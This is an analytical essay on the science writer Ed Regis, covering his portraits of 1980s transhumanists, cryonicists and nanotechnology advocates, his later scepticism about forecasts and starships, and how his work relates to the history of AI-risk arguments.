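# Ed Regis's skeptical irony about technological utopias and its place in the history of AI risk

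## Who Ed Regis is and how his 1990 book portrays technological visionaries

Ed Regis (born 1944) is an American philosopher and science writer. Since the 1980s he has written about people with very ambitious technological plans, such as reviving the frozen dead, building goods atom by atom or flying to other stars. His best-known book about them, *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), profiles engineers and enthusiasts in 1980s America whose ideas contributed to transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take humans beyond their present biological limits. Regis's portraits now appear in histories of AI risk because some early arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence took place on an email list of the extropians, a libertarian-leaning group of transhumanists.

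Most of Regis's subjects were techno-utopians who believed that technology would remove the basic limits of human life, such as scarcity, aging and death. He usually reports their plans with sympathy and without open mockery, but he lets their presumption show. "Skeptical irony" describes this approach reasonably well, though reviewers disagreed about how skeptical it was, and some of the people he portrayed recommended the book to their friends.

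### From ethics to *Omni*

Regis taught philosophy at Howard University for fifteen years. He explained why he changed careers in an interview with *Cryonics* (1990), the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a California organisation that freezes the dead. An episode of Carl Sagan's *Cosmos* described a 400-year voyage in a space ark. Regis, who specialised in ethics, wondered whether it would be right to launch such a trip, since whole generations would be born and die on board. He wrote a paper on the question and presented it at a conference at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

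At the same conference he heard David Criswell explain how to take the sun apart. Regis thought it was the stupidest idea he had ever heard, and he was livid that taxpayers were supporting such work. Then Criswell sent him the paper, and the more Regis read, the more plausible the scheme looked. He proposed an article about it to the science magazine *Omni*, which bought it, and this began his second career. In his later work he often takes readers through the same change of mind, showing them why an idea that first sounds idiotic might not be.

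His first book as sole author, *Who Got Einstein's Office?* (1987), was about the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where theorists have no duties except to think. Geoff Wisner, reviewing it that year, noticed Regis's half-mocking names for the place, such as "Platonic Heaven", and a chatty style that he thought Regis overdid. Regis was already playing the layman who reports what clever people tell him. In one scene that Wisner retells, Regis sat through a lecture on instantons and admitted to the physicist Freeman Dyson that he hadn't understood it. Dyson replied that he had understood no more than Regis.

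After *Great Mambo Chicken*, Regis wrote *Nano* (1995), on nanotechnology, and books on viruses, germ warfare, synthetic biology, the Hindenburg and genetically modified rice. His latest book, *Starbound* (Cambridge University Press, 2024), is about the difficulty of interstellar travel. Library Journal's reviewer notes that the title can mean either that humans are bound for the stars or that they are bound to the one they have. Regis does not extend this doubt to science itself. In a passage on the London Review of Books page *Ed Regis*, he calls science "fabulously successful" at accumulating knowledge.

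### The people and their plans

Regis told Cryonics that for his 1990 book he wanted the most far-out ideas he could find, provided that none of them broke a known law of nature. This rule excluded crackpots, whom he defined as people whose proposals do break one, such as the inventor of a perpetual motion machine. The only idea in the book that he refused to believe in was travel into the past, which he rejected by appealing to what he called the laws of metaphysics.

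The most practical of his subjects is Bob Truax, a rocket engineer who built the steam-powered craft in which the stuntman Evel Knievel tried to jump the Snake River Canyon. Truax wanted to launch the first person into space in a private vehicle and to make spaceflight affordable for ordinary people. He also hoped to do something about aging. While Regis was interviewing him at home in January 1988, Truax blurted out that he would like to have his head frozen when he had the money.

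Regis's book proposal had not included cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. Customers can choose to preserve the whole body or only the head, on the theory that the brain holds the person and that a society able to repair a frozen brain could also supply a new body. In 1990 Alcor charged $120,000 for a body and much less for a head. On the first day of the Truax interview, police took Alcor's Mike Darwin in for questioning. Saul Kent, an Alcor member, had let its team remove the head of his mother, Dora, and the Riverside County coroner wanted to autopsy it. Regis read about this in the morning paper, found it "unimaginably weird", and went to see for himself. He used the Dora Kent case to tie the book together.

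Thawing was the obvious problem, since freezing ruptures tissue and nobody knew how to repair the damage. A possible solution came from Eric Drexler, who proposed molecular nanotechnology, a way of manufacturing things with molecule-sized machines, called assemblers, that place atoms to specification. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), quote his description of an assembler as a computer-controlled arm, much like a factory robot of the 1980s, which adds a few atoms at a time to a workpiece by making and breaking chemical bonds. They also quote an earlier version from 1986, in which an assembler contains about a million atoms in as many as ten thousand moving parts, and has arms for building copies of itself. A single assembler would take ages to build anything of visible size, so it would first have to make copies, which would then make more.

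Such machines, if they worked, could go through a frozen body cell by cell. One enthusiast told Regis that you "drop the head into a bucket of nanomachinery" and a body grows from the neck.

Hans Moravec, who headed the robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed leaving the body behind through uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. The uploaded mind could then have a new body, such as the "bush robot", whose limbs branch repeatedly into finer and finer fingers. Moravec used his theory in a legal declaration supporting Alcor when it went to court to stop the autopsy of Dora Kent's head.

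On a larger scale, Criswell would remove material from the sun to make it last longer, and others would take apart the outer planets and use their material to catch enough sunlight for a population of trillions. The computer scientist Dave Jefferson had written programs in which foxes, rabbits and grass evolve, and he believed these populations were alive. The chickens in the title were real, and were raised under higher than normal gravity. Keith Henson appears almost everywhere in the book, as a founder of the L5 Society for space colonies, a lecturer on nanotechnology and a participant in the Dora Kent affair. Before Regis, journalists had tended to treat cryonics as an isolated freak story. The cryonicist Steve Bridge, in a review that Henson reposted in *Cryonics background material available* (1992), credited Regis as the first outsider to see that it belonged to a wider subculture.

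### What "hubristic mania" means

Regis calls what these people share "fin-de-siècle hubristic mania". *Fin de siècle* is French for "end of the century" and suggests a feeling that a new age is about to start. Hubris is the Greek word for the pride of a mortal who believes he can equal the gods. *Great Mambo Chicken & The Transhuman Condition by Ed Regis*, a 2012 blog post, interprets the phrase as a desire for perfect knowledge and total control. A blog post is a weak source, but its interpretation fits the people in the book well enough. Drexler, for example, described his goal as complete control of the structure of matter.

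Bridge noticed that hubris does not end badly in Regis's book, as it does in Greek tragedy, and took the word for "a sort of compliment". In his reading, Regis lets his subjects suggest that their mania may be justified and that their plans might work. Charles Oliver, who reviewed the book in Reason's *Weird Science*, heard more of a reproach, writing that "even the appreciative Regis" calls these people arrogant several times. Both readings are fair, since Regis accuses his subjects of hubris but does not show them punished for it.

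### How the irony works

The book opens with Saul Kent having a surgical team remove his mother's head, in the hope that she will one day return to life and perhaps to youth. Darwin and Ralph Whelan reprint this opening in their review for Cryonics. The last thing on Kent's mind is that "they'd all wind up being investigated for murder". Regis tells the story from Kent's point of view, so the beheading seems sensible and the police investigation comes as a surprise.

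He does something similar in a single phrase. In a definition Oliver quotes, he says humans will reach the transhuman condition when they "have gone everywhere, done all things, and so on". The "and so on" shows that he wasn't simply cheering.

Often Regis goes further and presents a subject's thinking in his own narration. Henson signs up for cryonics after reflecting that it would be really stupid to be one of the last people to die, which Regis prints in italics as a private thought. Bridge's one complaint about the book was that Henson had never in his life kept a thought private. Regis uses the same technique in the passage on Jefferson's programs, from which *The New Atlantis* quotes at length. If programs can replicate, mutate and learn, Regis asks, "then why couldn't they be considered in some sense alive?" He is putting Jefferson's argument in his own words, and he follows it with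 Jefferson's own statement that a population of artificial rabbits shows all the qualities of a living one. The *New Atlantis* blogger found the claim funny, given that some free screensavers are now more advanced than Jefferson's programs, but turned to another writer, Steve Talbott, for a rebuttal. Talbott argues that such researchers mistake the logic of a program for a thing in the world.

The technique is easiest to see in Regis's description of a box that makes beef. Drexler had the idea as a student at MIT in the late 1970s. Grass contains much the same atoms as meat in a different arrangement, so a machine that could place atoms to order could turn grass into meat. Regis presents this as kitchen instructions. "You'd open the box, shovel in a quantity of cheap raw materials", he writes in the passage that Oliver quotes, and he suggests dirt, straw or grass clippings. You close the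 box, the assemblers break some chemical bonds and make others, and after a while "out would roll a wad of fresh beef".

Regis covers all the unsolved engineering in a single matter-of-fact clause. He makes no explicit comment, and any judgement is in his choice of words like "shovel" and "wad".

Five years later he retold the story in *It's a Small, Small World*, a Reason article adapted from *Nano*. The box is now a "meat machine" about the size of a microwave oven. You put in grass or old bicycle tires, fiddle with the controls, and get beef two hours later. Regis concedes that the idea sounded incredible, but then makes it harder to laugh at by pointing out that it also sounds incredible that cattle make beef from only grass, air, water and sunlight. A cow puts molecules into the required arrangement, and Drexler's machine would do the same.

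The cow proves that molecular machinery can turn grass into beef, so the plan breaks no law of nature and passes Regis's test. But a cow uses living cells, takes a year or more, and grows a whole animal in the process. It is no evidence that tiny conveyor belts and robot arms could do the same, let alone in two hours.

In Oliver's review, the passage about the box ends with a warning that without safeguards the robots will go on making beef until the whole universe is "a giant rump roast". This is a comic version of grey goo, the scenario in which self-copying nanomachines consume the living world. The fear is older than Drexler. Freitas and Merkle trace worries about machines that multiply and displace life back to writers of the 1910s. On the printed evidence, the rump roast joke is Oliver's rather than Regis's. It comes after Oliver's closing quotation mark and sounds like his other asides,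 such as calling Alcor's customers "stiffs, er, clients". Regis's own retelling goes from the beef to the cow without mentioning a roast, and in the beef-box passages he leaves the mockery to the reader. Oliver may still have been paraphrasing something in the book.

### What the reviewers made of it

Nearly everyone agreed about the book's tone. In his review of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Howard Rheingold compared Regis to an anthropologist on an expedition and found him "often funny but never condescending". The Publishers Weekly review called the book hilarious but sympathetic. Darwin and Whelan thought it fair and accurate and had no doubt that it would be good for cryonics. In their summary, Regis agrees with the reader that the people he describes look nuts, but asks what if they're not.

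Several of these witnesses had a stake in the matter. Darwin is a character in the book, and police had questioned him in its central case. Rheingold cheerfully admits that the *Whole Earth* publications had helped seed the beliefs Regis describes. Still, these people would have noticed if Regis had written an unfair attack.

Readers disagreed about what the book implies about its subjects. In the Usenet thread where Henson posted the reviews, a reader named Stephen Morris had just recommended the cryonics chapter as a "skeptical (and rather funny) account", and had put the word "science" in quotation marks. Bridge finished the same pages thinking that all this might really be possible. Henson replied to Morris that Regis did not want cryonics for himself but never doubted that its followers were serious. That matches the *Cryonics* interview, in which Regis called himself "a rather conventional,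 conservative guy" and said he had no wish to become a computer program or go to Mars. When the interviewer asked about signing up to be frozen, he complained about the number of forms. But he believed that everything in the book except time travel was possible.

The most serious objection came from Oliver, who was reminded of medieval theologians counting angels on the head of a pin, because Regis's subjects talk at length about what advanced machines could do and hardly at all about how to make them. For example, little robots could certainly repair cells if we had robots with that ability, but that doesn't explain how to build them.

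One could take this gap as the point of the book. On that reading, Regis lets his visionaries talk until the missing step becomes obvious, and Oliver read him correctly by noticing it. The contrast with Truax, who had at least built a rocket and strapped a man into it, would support this, as would Regis's remark in the *Cryonics* interview that the usual ten-to-thirty-year forecasts for nanotechnology seemed to him "wildly optimistic".

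But that remark comes from an interview, and the book's design suggests otherwise. Regis's rule was to ask only whether nature forbids a thing. An idea with no known route to a working machine passes that test as easily as one with a prototype, so he didn't have to ask Oliver's question. He told Cryonics that his overriding aim was to write a book people would have fun reading. The New Atlantis blogger, who admired the result, counted only a few pages here and there of serious criticism. Regis's silence doesn't prove that the visionaries had no answer, since by 1995 he was himself describing several of Drexler's proposed routes to an assembler. The gap is therefore mostly an omission, though he included enough for a reader like Oliver to turn it into a criticism. When the interviewer pressed him for a date by which any of this might arrive, Regis declined, saying he had no principle on which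 to base a guess.

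## Nanotechnology and his turn against forecasts

### *Nano* and the year 2010

In 1990 Regis called the usual ten-to-thirty-year forecasts for nanotechnology wildly optimistic. Five years later, he repeated one in *Nano*. Peter Atkins, an Oxford physical chemist who reviewed the book in Times Higher Education's *Drexler* (1995), gave the date as perhaps as little as 15 years away, or 2010. By then, tiny surgeons would be skewering viruses in the blood, and a box in every kitchen would turn old toys and rubber tyres into a filet mignon or a jet engine. The date comes from a hostile summary of how Regis presented Drexler's vision, so it is poor evidence of what Regis himself expected. But none of the reviewers noticed him raising his doubts from 1990.

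In *Nano*, the first step towards an assembler is a protein. Chemists would make a chain of amino acids that folds up into a machine or part of one. Regis cited two signs that this was close: the atomic force microscope and a molecular "railway", in which one part of a molecule shuttles between stations on another. Atkins replied in his review that chemists had made the railway by an entirely different procedure and that the microscope works on entirely different principles, so neither shows that assemblers are close. He also mocked a proposed axle made of carbyne, a chain of carbon atoms, because someone would first have to make carbyne less reactive. Oliver had made the same objection to the 1990 book, but Atkins made it with knowledge of the chemistry.

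Atkins called *Nano* an "uncritical hagiography". He had looked for irony in the book and was confident that there was none. The Kirkus review *NANO* (1995) also says that Regis "all but canonizes Drexler", and that he portrays doubting scientists as dinosaurs. The Publishers Weekly review *Nano* says only that Regis seems more optimistic than the critics.

Cliff Lampe, in *Review:Nano*, written for the technology site Slashdot about 1999, reports that Regis compares the believers in nanotechnology to a cult, with Drexler as the charismatic leader and a nearly blind faith that a utopian Breakthrough will come. That sounds like the Regis of *Great Mambo Chicken*. But Lampe, who counts himself a believer, also thinks that Regis wants to convert people, and compares Regis's method to the Gospel of Matthew. He finds the book biased in Drexler's favour and unfair to the physicist Richard Feynman,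 who had raised the idea of atomic-scale machinery decades earlier and whom Regis portrays as a curmudgeon. One Slashdot reader thought that Regis tried to play down the cultishness and sometimes succumbed to it himself. If so, Regis brought up the cult to answer the charge, and Lampe contradicts Atkins much less than the cult comparison suggests.

On this evidence, *Nano* is mostly advocacy. Some of the disagreement may still come from Regis's manner, because he jokes with a straight face and relies on readers to notice. Atkins evidently read the book's passage about the meat machine that runs on old bicycle tires and took it as part of a sales pitch.

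### The Doomslayer

Regis was no more detached two years later, when he profiled the economist Julian Simon for *Wired*. He began by listing familiar fears, which he called the Litany, that resources are running out, species are dying off, and the world is getting poorer. He then declared every one of them false. Dave Karpf, in *The two bets* (2023), quotes the passage and says that Regis gives Simon "the full hagiographic treatment". Karpf is a former environmental activist and a critic of the old *Wired*, but the lines he quotes support his description. In one, Simon springs onto the world stage as "The Doomslayer", swinging a sword that goes "thwick-thwack".

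Simon was famous for a bet he made in 1980 with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted famine and scarcity. Ehrlich wagered that the prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. After adjusting for inflation, they fell, and Simon collected $576.07. Karpf points out that prices were unusually high in 1980. When economists simulated the same bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, Ehrlich's side would have won 63% of the time. Karpf found none of this in the profile.

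In the profile, Regis distrusts predictions of doom but shows little distrust of forecasting in general. He enthusiastically backs Simon's forecast that human ingenuity will keep making resources more abundant.

### The 2001 interview

By December 2001 Regis was dismissing technological forecasts. In Nanotechnology Now's *Ed Regis Interview December 2001* (2001), he said that he was not a fan of predictions and had expected nothing in particular from technology, but was amazed at how fast it was moving. He made one exception for molecular nanotechnology, where he said progress had been "slim to nil". In about 15 years of following the field, he had seen conferences, books, institutes, newsletters and "matching grants and unmatching grants", but no substantial progress toward the goal. He answered "You've got to be joking" when the interviewer asked what would change once the technology was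 mature.

The interviewer also asked what breakthroughs to expect in 5, 10 and 25 years. Regis said that writing two books about the future had taught him that making predictions was futile, especially when they were timed in neat multiples of five years. He said a fabulous breakthrough might come tomorrow or in 100 years, and nobody knows when or if it will. His view had changed less than this suggests, since he had already refused to give *Cryonics* a date in 1990, and *Nano* looks more like the exception.

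In 2001 Regis drew new advice from this. Asked how the public could help avoid dangers such as grey goo, he said people should forget about nanotechnology scenarios, good or bad, and concern themselves with other things, since there had already been more theorizing "than is probably healthy". He gave the same answer when the interviewer asked how society and industry should prepare, which suggests he did not mean the advice only for laymen. He saw no reason why "we" could not wait until the technology arrived and adapt to it then. He argued that people had coped with the moon landing, the Concorde, heart transplants, cloned sheep and "truly stylish Japanese sports cars".

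He also told the interviewer that he "used to be a big fan of Extropianism", which is more than he had admitted to *Cryonics*. He said he lost his enthusiasm because the philosophy makes people dissatisfied with what they have, and "always seeking more is a kind of curse". He also objected to an ideal language that extropians favoured, though he had forgotten its name, because certain things could not be said in it, which he regarded as thought control.

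Neither reason concerns failed forecasts. The complaint about seeking more challenges a central idea of the movement, whose founder had changed his name from Max O'Connor to Max More. More explained that the name expressed his goal, "always to improve, never to be static" (Regis 1994, quoted in Bostrom 2005, *A History of Transhumanist Thought*). Regis apparently did not consider this goal a curse when he reported it.

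### Whether society can wait

Regis's argument for waiting starts from the plausible premise that nobody can predict when these technologies will arrive. But if a breakthrough may come tomorrow, as he said himself, not knowing the date is no reason to put off preparing. His argument therefore also depends on his examples, which have two things in common. The errors were recoverable, since a failed heart transplant kills one patient and surgeons can do the next one differently. People also had enough warning, because doctors, regulators and customers could adjust to each technology faster than it spread.

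Karpf gives another example, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, which governments agreed on after scientists had found a hole in it. This was accommodation after the fact, much as Regis recommends, and it worked because the damage was slow and the layer could recover.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on these two conditions. Suppose that safeguards against a new technology take six years to build. If the world gets ten years' notice before the technology can do harm, waiting is fine, and anyone who starts early may be paying for protection against something that never arrives. If it gets two years' notice, it will go four years without protection. With a 5% chance of a serious accident in each of those years, the chance of at least one is about 19%.

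Suppose also that the technology has only a 10% chance of arriving, that the safeguards cost $500 million, and that an accident would cost $10 billion. Waiting would then cost an average of about $185 million in accidents plus $50 million for safeguards, which society would build late and only if the technology arrived. That is less than half the cost of preparing now, so Regis would be right even with too little warning. But if an accident cost $10 trillion, the average loss from waiting would be about $185 billion, and waiting would make sense only if the chance of the technology arriving were below roughly 1 in 3,700. If an accident killed everyone, society could not accommodate the technology afterward.

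In the same history of transhumanism, published in 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally for taking superintelligence, molecular nanotechnology and uploading seriously. He defined superintelligence as an intellect far beyond the best human minds. Even someone who thought it quite improbable that any of these technologies would arrive soon should take them seriously, he wrote, "in view of their extreme impact". He considered the difficulty of building assemblers, and the time it would take, "very difficult to settle in advance". Bostrom and Regis agreed about how little anyone could foresee, but they gave opposite advice.

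The trouble with Bostrom's argument is that it seems to work for any disaster, however far-fetched, if it is big enough. It also assumes that attention does some good. Regis could reply that nobody can build safeguards for a machine that nobody knows how to design, and that twenty more workshops would not have helped. This is his best defence, and the same invented figures can be used to estimate its effect. Early safeguards against the $10 trillion accident would still be worth nearly $1.9 billion if they had one chance in a hundred of working, but at one chance in a thousand they would be worth less than they cost.

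Grey goo is one case where thinking ahead may have produced something useful. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) reports that he and Chris Phoenix had written a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that don't copy themselves. He also complains that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and distracted from more serious issues, and Regis would surely have agreed. But the safer design came from people theorizing about a machine that didn't exist, which Regis had told everyone to stop doing.

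### How the forecasts came out

No one had built assemblers by the end of 2010, or by the end of 2025. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil had expected "full molecular nanotechnology" by around 2025. *The slow road to digital matter*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog *Soft Machines*, considers why it hasn't arrived. Drexler's supporters tend to blame a scientific establishment that feared disruption. Jones doubts this, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a scientist's career, and if the technology were easy to build, someone in China would probably have done it by now. He thinks it more likely that the proponents underestimated the practical problems. He listed six of these in 2005 and sees little progress on them since.

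His third explanation is more fundamental. Living cells prove that molecular machinery is possible, but they don't work like small factories. At that scale molecules jostle constantly, surfaces stick to each other, and inertia hardly matters, so cells rely on parts that assemble themselves and change shape. Researchers who copied these methods have built molecular motors and structures out of DNA, whereas Drexler had borrowed from mechanical engineering. This difference is another reason to doubt the cow comparison Regis used in 1995. Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* summarises a related objection that the chemist Richard Smalley had made in 2001: an assembler's fingers would be too fat to get at single atoms and too sticky to let go of them.

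Regis did not conclude that assemblers were impossible. In *MOLECULAR MANUFACTURING*, a short Edge essay that is very probably his answer to the site's annual question for 2009, he claims that nothing has more potential to change everything. The idea sounds fatuous, he writes, until you remember that whales and sumo wrestlers also built themselves up from tiny beginnings. Nobody knows whether Smalley's objection was right. The essay gives no date, and Regis worries mainly about what people without jobs would do all day, since "there is only so much golf you can play".

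Drexler himself did badly at predicting dates. The scoring of his forecasts seems to go back to Maxwell Tabarrok, who in *A double feature on the Extropians* (2023) introduced a retrospective on forecasts that Drexler, Nick Szabo and five other extropians made in 1995. They had estimated, for example, when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids would exist. Drexler reportedly came last of the seven, having expected complete assemblers, revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds by 2026. But in 1986 he had correctly written that a worldwide hypertext system could exist within a decade.

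Broader reviews support Regis's doubts about long-range dates. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted each other. Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, graded old forecasts by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that the forecasts also did poorly.

More recently, AI forecasts have missed in the other direction. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. A reader who took their "six months"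 to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. In 2025 many readers had accused Todd himself of believing the industry's hype, but his own forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too slow.

Forecasts can be accurate over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the results. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also fairly close on most of the other tests, though they underestimated progress on one, Cybench, by 20 percentage points. Regis's claim that there is no way to know in advance is too strong for questions like these, where the measure is exact and the horizon is about a year, but it holds up well over decades. Forecast dates can be too early or too late, however, and waiting is safe only when a technology develops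 more slowly than forecast, as nanotechnology did.

In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned that some technologies were too dangerous to develop, and Drexler's nanotechnology worried him most. Philip Ball, in *Techno-pipe dreams*, published in the magazine *Aeon*, thinks Joy's fears sound remarkably like current ones about superintelligent AI, and he compares the part that AI plays today to that of grey goo in the late 1990s. The fears and promises are similar in style, and Ball is right that a frightening scenario can become famous even if nobody has built the machine it describes. But the comparison fails on the state of the technology. Joy was afraid of a device that nobody had built and that faced a specific chemical objection, whereas people who worry about AI are extrapolating from systems that are in use and have improved faster than most forecasters expected.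 Ball himself recalls that around 2000 AI "didn't seem to be getting very far". Anyone who judged AI then by its progress so far, as Regis judged nanotechnology, would have dismissed it.

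## His test for a deluded technology

In 2001 Regis advised people to ignore future technologies until they arrived. By 2015 he had a test for identifying technologies he thought people should stop. His book *Monsters* (2015) describes what he calls pathological technologies, whose promoters dismiss or hide serious costs and dangers. The test needs no forecast dates, because it looks mainly at how people behave around a technology. Regis thinks emotion drives this behavior. In an interview with Kalb (2016), *Q&A with Ed Regis*, he compared it to being head over heels in love with someone you know is wrong for you, except that the loved one is a machine.

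Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review* lists his four criteria:

1. The project is enormous in its size or its aims.
2. It comes from an "emotional fever" more than from practical needs.
3. Its supporters systematically minimise the risks.
4. There is an "extreme mismatch" between its costs and its benefits.

Regis compares these to the warning signs of a heart attack, which a fairly healthy person can also have. A project that shows all four may still turn out fine, but he thinks you would be foolish to ignore them.

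### The Hindenburg and the weaker cases

Regis bases his test on the German airship Hindenburg, which held more than seven million cubic feet of hydrogen and burned in little more than thirty seconds at Lakehurst, New Jersey, in 1937. The fire killed 36 people, according to Science News' *‘Monsters’ examines a history of technological hubris*. Regis (2015) recounts in *Monsters* that accidental fires had already destroyed 21 hydrogen airships by then. Britain's air minister had called one of them, the R 101, "safe as a house—except for the millionth chance", and died in it with 47 others. Even after Lakehurst, the builders filled a sister ship with hydrogen and flew it thirty times, often under a captain scarred for life by the Hindenburg fire. The benefit was small, since zeppelins carried at most 72 passengers.

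Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2016), a review of *Monsters*, accepts Regis's verdict on airships but puts less blame on hydrogen. The US Navy could use helium, which doesn't burn, and it still lost four of its five rigid airships to storms or structural failure. An airship strong enough for any weather would have been too heavy to fly. If that is right, Regis was right to choose airships but overrated the danger of hydrogen.

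The book's next case is Project Plowshare, an American programme of 1957 to 1974 for digging harbours and canals with nuclear bombs. A new canal across Panama would have taken between 260 and more than 700 of them. The physicist Edward Teller, the project's main champion, expected a smaller blast in Alaska to trap all but 10 or 20 percent of the radioactive by-products underground. At that rate, the canal would have released the by-products of 26 to 140 bombs, so Regis has good grounds for saying that Teller played the danger down. The Fourmilab reviewer replies that the government ran 26 test explosions, found the radiation risk unacceptable and stopped, which the reviewer considers the right way to decide such things. Regis's criteria leave it unclear whether Teller's attitude to the risk counts or the government's eventual one.

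He is least convincing about the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 while it was being built in Texas. As evidence of emotional fever, he quotes a physicist who called the work "primarily spiritual". The Open Letters Monthly reviewer reasonably answers that physicists may use figurative language like anybody else. The machine was expensive, but it posed no unusual danger for its supporters to hide.

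### Which spaceflight passes

Regis does not think every big, romantic project is pathological. In *Interstellar Travel as Delusional Fantasy* (2015), which Scientific American excerpted from the book, he exempts the Apollo moon programme for two reasons. It was wildly expensive, but he thinks the benefits were in proportion to the cost. Its dangers were also too obvious to hide, because rockets kept exploding on camera and President Kennedy told the public that the work would be hard.

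Space tourism isn't pathological by Regis's test either. It is small and fairly cheap, and the fatal crash of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo in October 2014 was widely reported. He finds the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station harder to classify. NASA minimised the shuttle's risks until two shuttles were lost with their crews, and Regis thinks the science was a poor return on the money. He complains that the shuttle existed to supply the station, which existed to justify the shuttle's trips. He adds that a technology can be pointless, naive or silly without being pathological.

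His reasoning about Apollo's benefits is a bit loose. The main benefit he names is proof that people could travel to another celestial body, but almost any first voyage would prove something similar, and a starship that arrived would prove a good deal more. The openness about danger is a better reason not to count Apollo as a deluded technology.

Starships fail his test completely. He finds in them "juvenile aspiration, magical thinking, systematic denial, and sheer silliness". In 1990 he had written sympathetically, and without open mockery, about plans to dismantle the sun. By 2015 he had lost most of that sympathy and was much more openly mocking.

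### The case against starships

Regis was reacting to the 100-Year Starship programme, which NASA and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded to achieve human interstellar flight within a century. He gives the basic arithmetic in Edge's *Being Told That Our Destiny Is Among The Stars*. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.22 light years away, or about 24.8 trillion miles. The Voyager 1 probe is moving away from us at 38,698 miles an hour, and at that speed the trip would take roughly 73,100 years. To arrive within a century, a ship would have to average about 28 million miles an hour, some 730 times Voyager's speed.

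Going faster takes enormous amounts of energy. Regis writes that a ship burning chemical fuel would need propellant with the mass of Jupiter to travel at a tenth of the speed of light. That is far too generous. A rocket has to carry its unburned fuel along with it, so the ratio of its mass at launch to its mass when empty grows exponentially:

launch mass ÷ empty mass = e^(speed gained ÷ exhaust speed)

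The best chemical exhausts reach about 4.5 kilometres a second, and a tenth of light speed is about 30,000 kilometres a second. The ratio of the rocket's fuelled mass to its empty mass would therefore be e to the power of about 6,700, a number with nearly 2,900 digits. The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms, so no available quantity of chemical fuel would be enough.

More exotic engines include one powered by antimatter, which physicists make only in tiny amounts and at enormous cost. The engine would also have to confine the antimatter and direct the exhaust. Regis dismisses space warps and pi-meson drives as mathematical abstractions that nobody knows to be feasible.

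Regis next considers collisions. A fleck of paint once cracked a shuttle window, and a starship would be moving thousands of times faster. He claims that hitting something as small as a grain of salt would be like meeting an H-bomb, which is a large exaggeration. A grain of salt weighs about 0.06 milligrams, and at a tenth of light speed it would strike with the energy of roughly six kilograms of TNT. Even at 99% of light speed, the energy would equal about eight tonnes of TNT, whereas an H-bomb releases the equivalent of a million tonnes or so. At a tenth of light speed, only an object of about nine kilograms would match that. His underlying point is still right, since six kilograms of TNT could wreck a ship, and the crew would have milliseconds to detect and deflect anything larger.

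Regis also considers the people on board. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal described a space ark in 1929, a hollow sphere about ten miles across with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants, and admitted that life there would be extremely dull. Regis adds radiation, epidemics, broken water systems, mutiny and charismatic religious leaders, all in a sealed vehicle that nobody could leave or rescue. The inhabitants would need courts and prisons. They might also arrive to find the planet taken, and he imagines them hoping for friendly natives "with a wide variety of interesting restaurants". The jokes are good, but he lists what could go wrong without estimating how likely any of it is. Small isolated societies on Earth have had many of the same troubles, and some lasted for centuries.

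He thinks the lack of a purpose matters more than any of these dangers. The voyage would take many generations, so the people who boarded the ship and the people who paid for it would all die before it arrived. If people need a second home, the Moon and Mars are far closer.

Regis is especially annoyed by the word "inevitable". The anthropologist Cameron Smith wrote in Scientific American in 2013 that a space ark was "technologically inevitable", and Regis rightly answers that nobody even knows whether one is possible. But this test is stricter than his 1990 rule about the laws of nature, which a space ark would pass easily. He now expects supporters to show that a thing can be built, as Oliver had wanted the nanotechnologists to do. He also changed his mind about cryonics. He told Kalb "It's just not going to work", though he said he had once regarded it more charitably.

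### What the defenders reply

The Fourmilab reviewer calls Regis's chapter on the starship symposium "pure spite". The reviewer points out that a symposium is not a technology, and that its participants were working out what future machines could do within the laws of physics. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did the same for spaceflight in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, calculating what rockets could achieve long before anyone knew in detail how to build them.

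This reply is a good defense of the research. The talks in Houston drew about a hundred people, cost little and endangered nobody, so the criteria about risks and costs hardly apply. Such calculations can also show that an idea won't work, as Tsiolkovsky's equation does for a chemical starship. But the reply doesn't justify calling a space ark inevitable or promising one within a hundred years.

The same reviewer says that pathological technologies can be recognised only in retrospect. The review's own history of the zeppelins suggests that this is too strong. Accidents wrecked six of the seven airships from LZ 2 to LZ 8, all before the First World War, and an observer could have drawn conclusions from that. Starships have no such record, so Regis has to rely on argument. It is also hard to know how often his warning signs give false alarms, because most of the cases in *Monsters* are failures.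 Finding out would require a count of the huge, beloved and oversold projects that worked.

Paul Gilster makes a more patient case in Centauri Dreams' *Defending the Interstellar Vision* (2012). He does not address Regis. He was answering the astrophysicist Adam Frank, who had written in The New York Times that people would have nowhere else to go for a very long time. Gilster calls the distances "intractable" and expects no probe to fly in the lifetime of today's researchers. He still wants a small share of society's resources for the work, because giving up would guarantee failure. If Apollo passes Regis's test because of candour about its difficulty, Gilster's candour should count for something too.

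Gilster also has the best response to Regis's complaint that no passenger would benefit. He imagines people first learning to live in large habitats within the solar system. Some of these might become self-sustaining and eventually drift outward on journeys of thousands of years. Their inhabitants would not be giving up the Earth for a distant planet, because they would already be at home. However, a habitat between the stars would still be beyond rescue.

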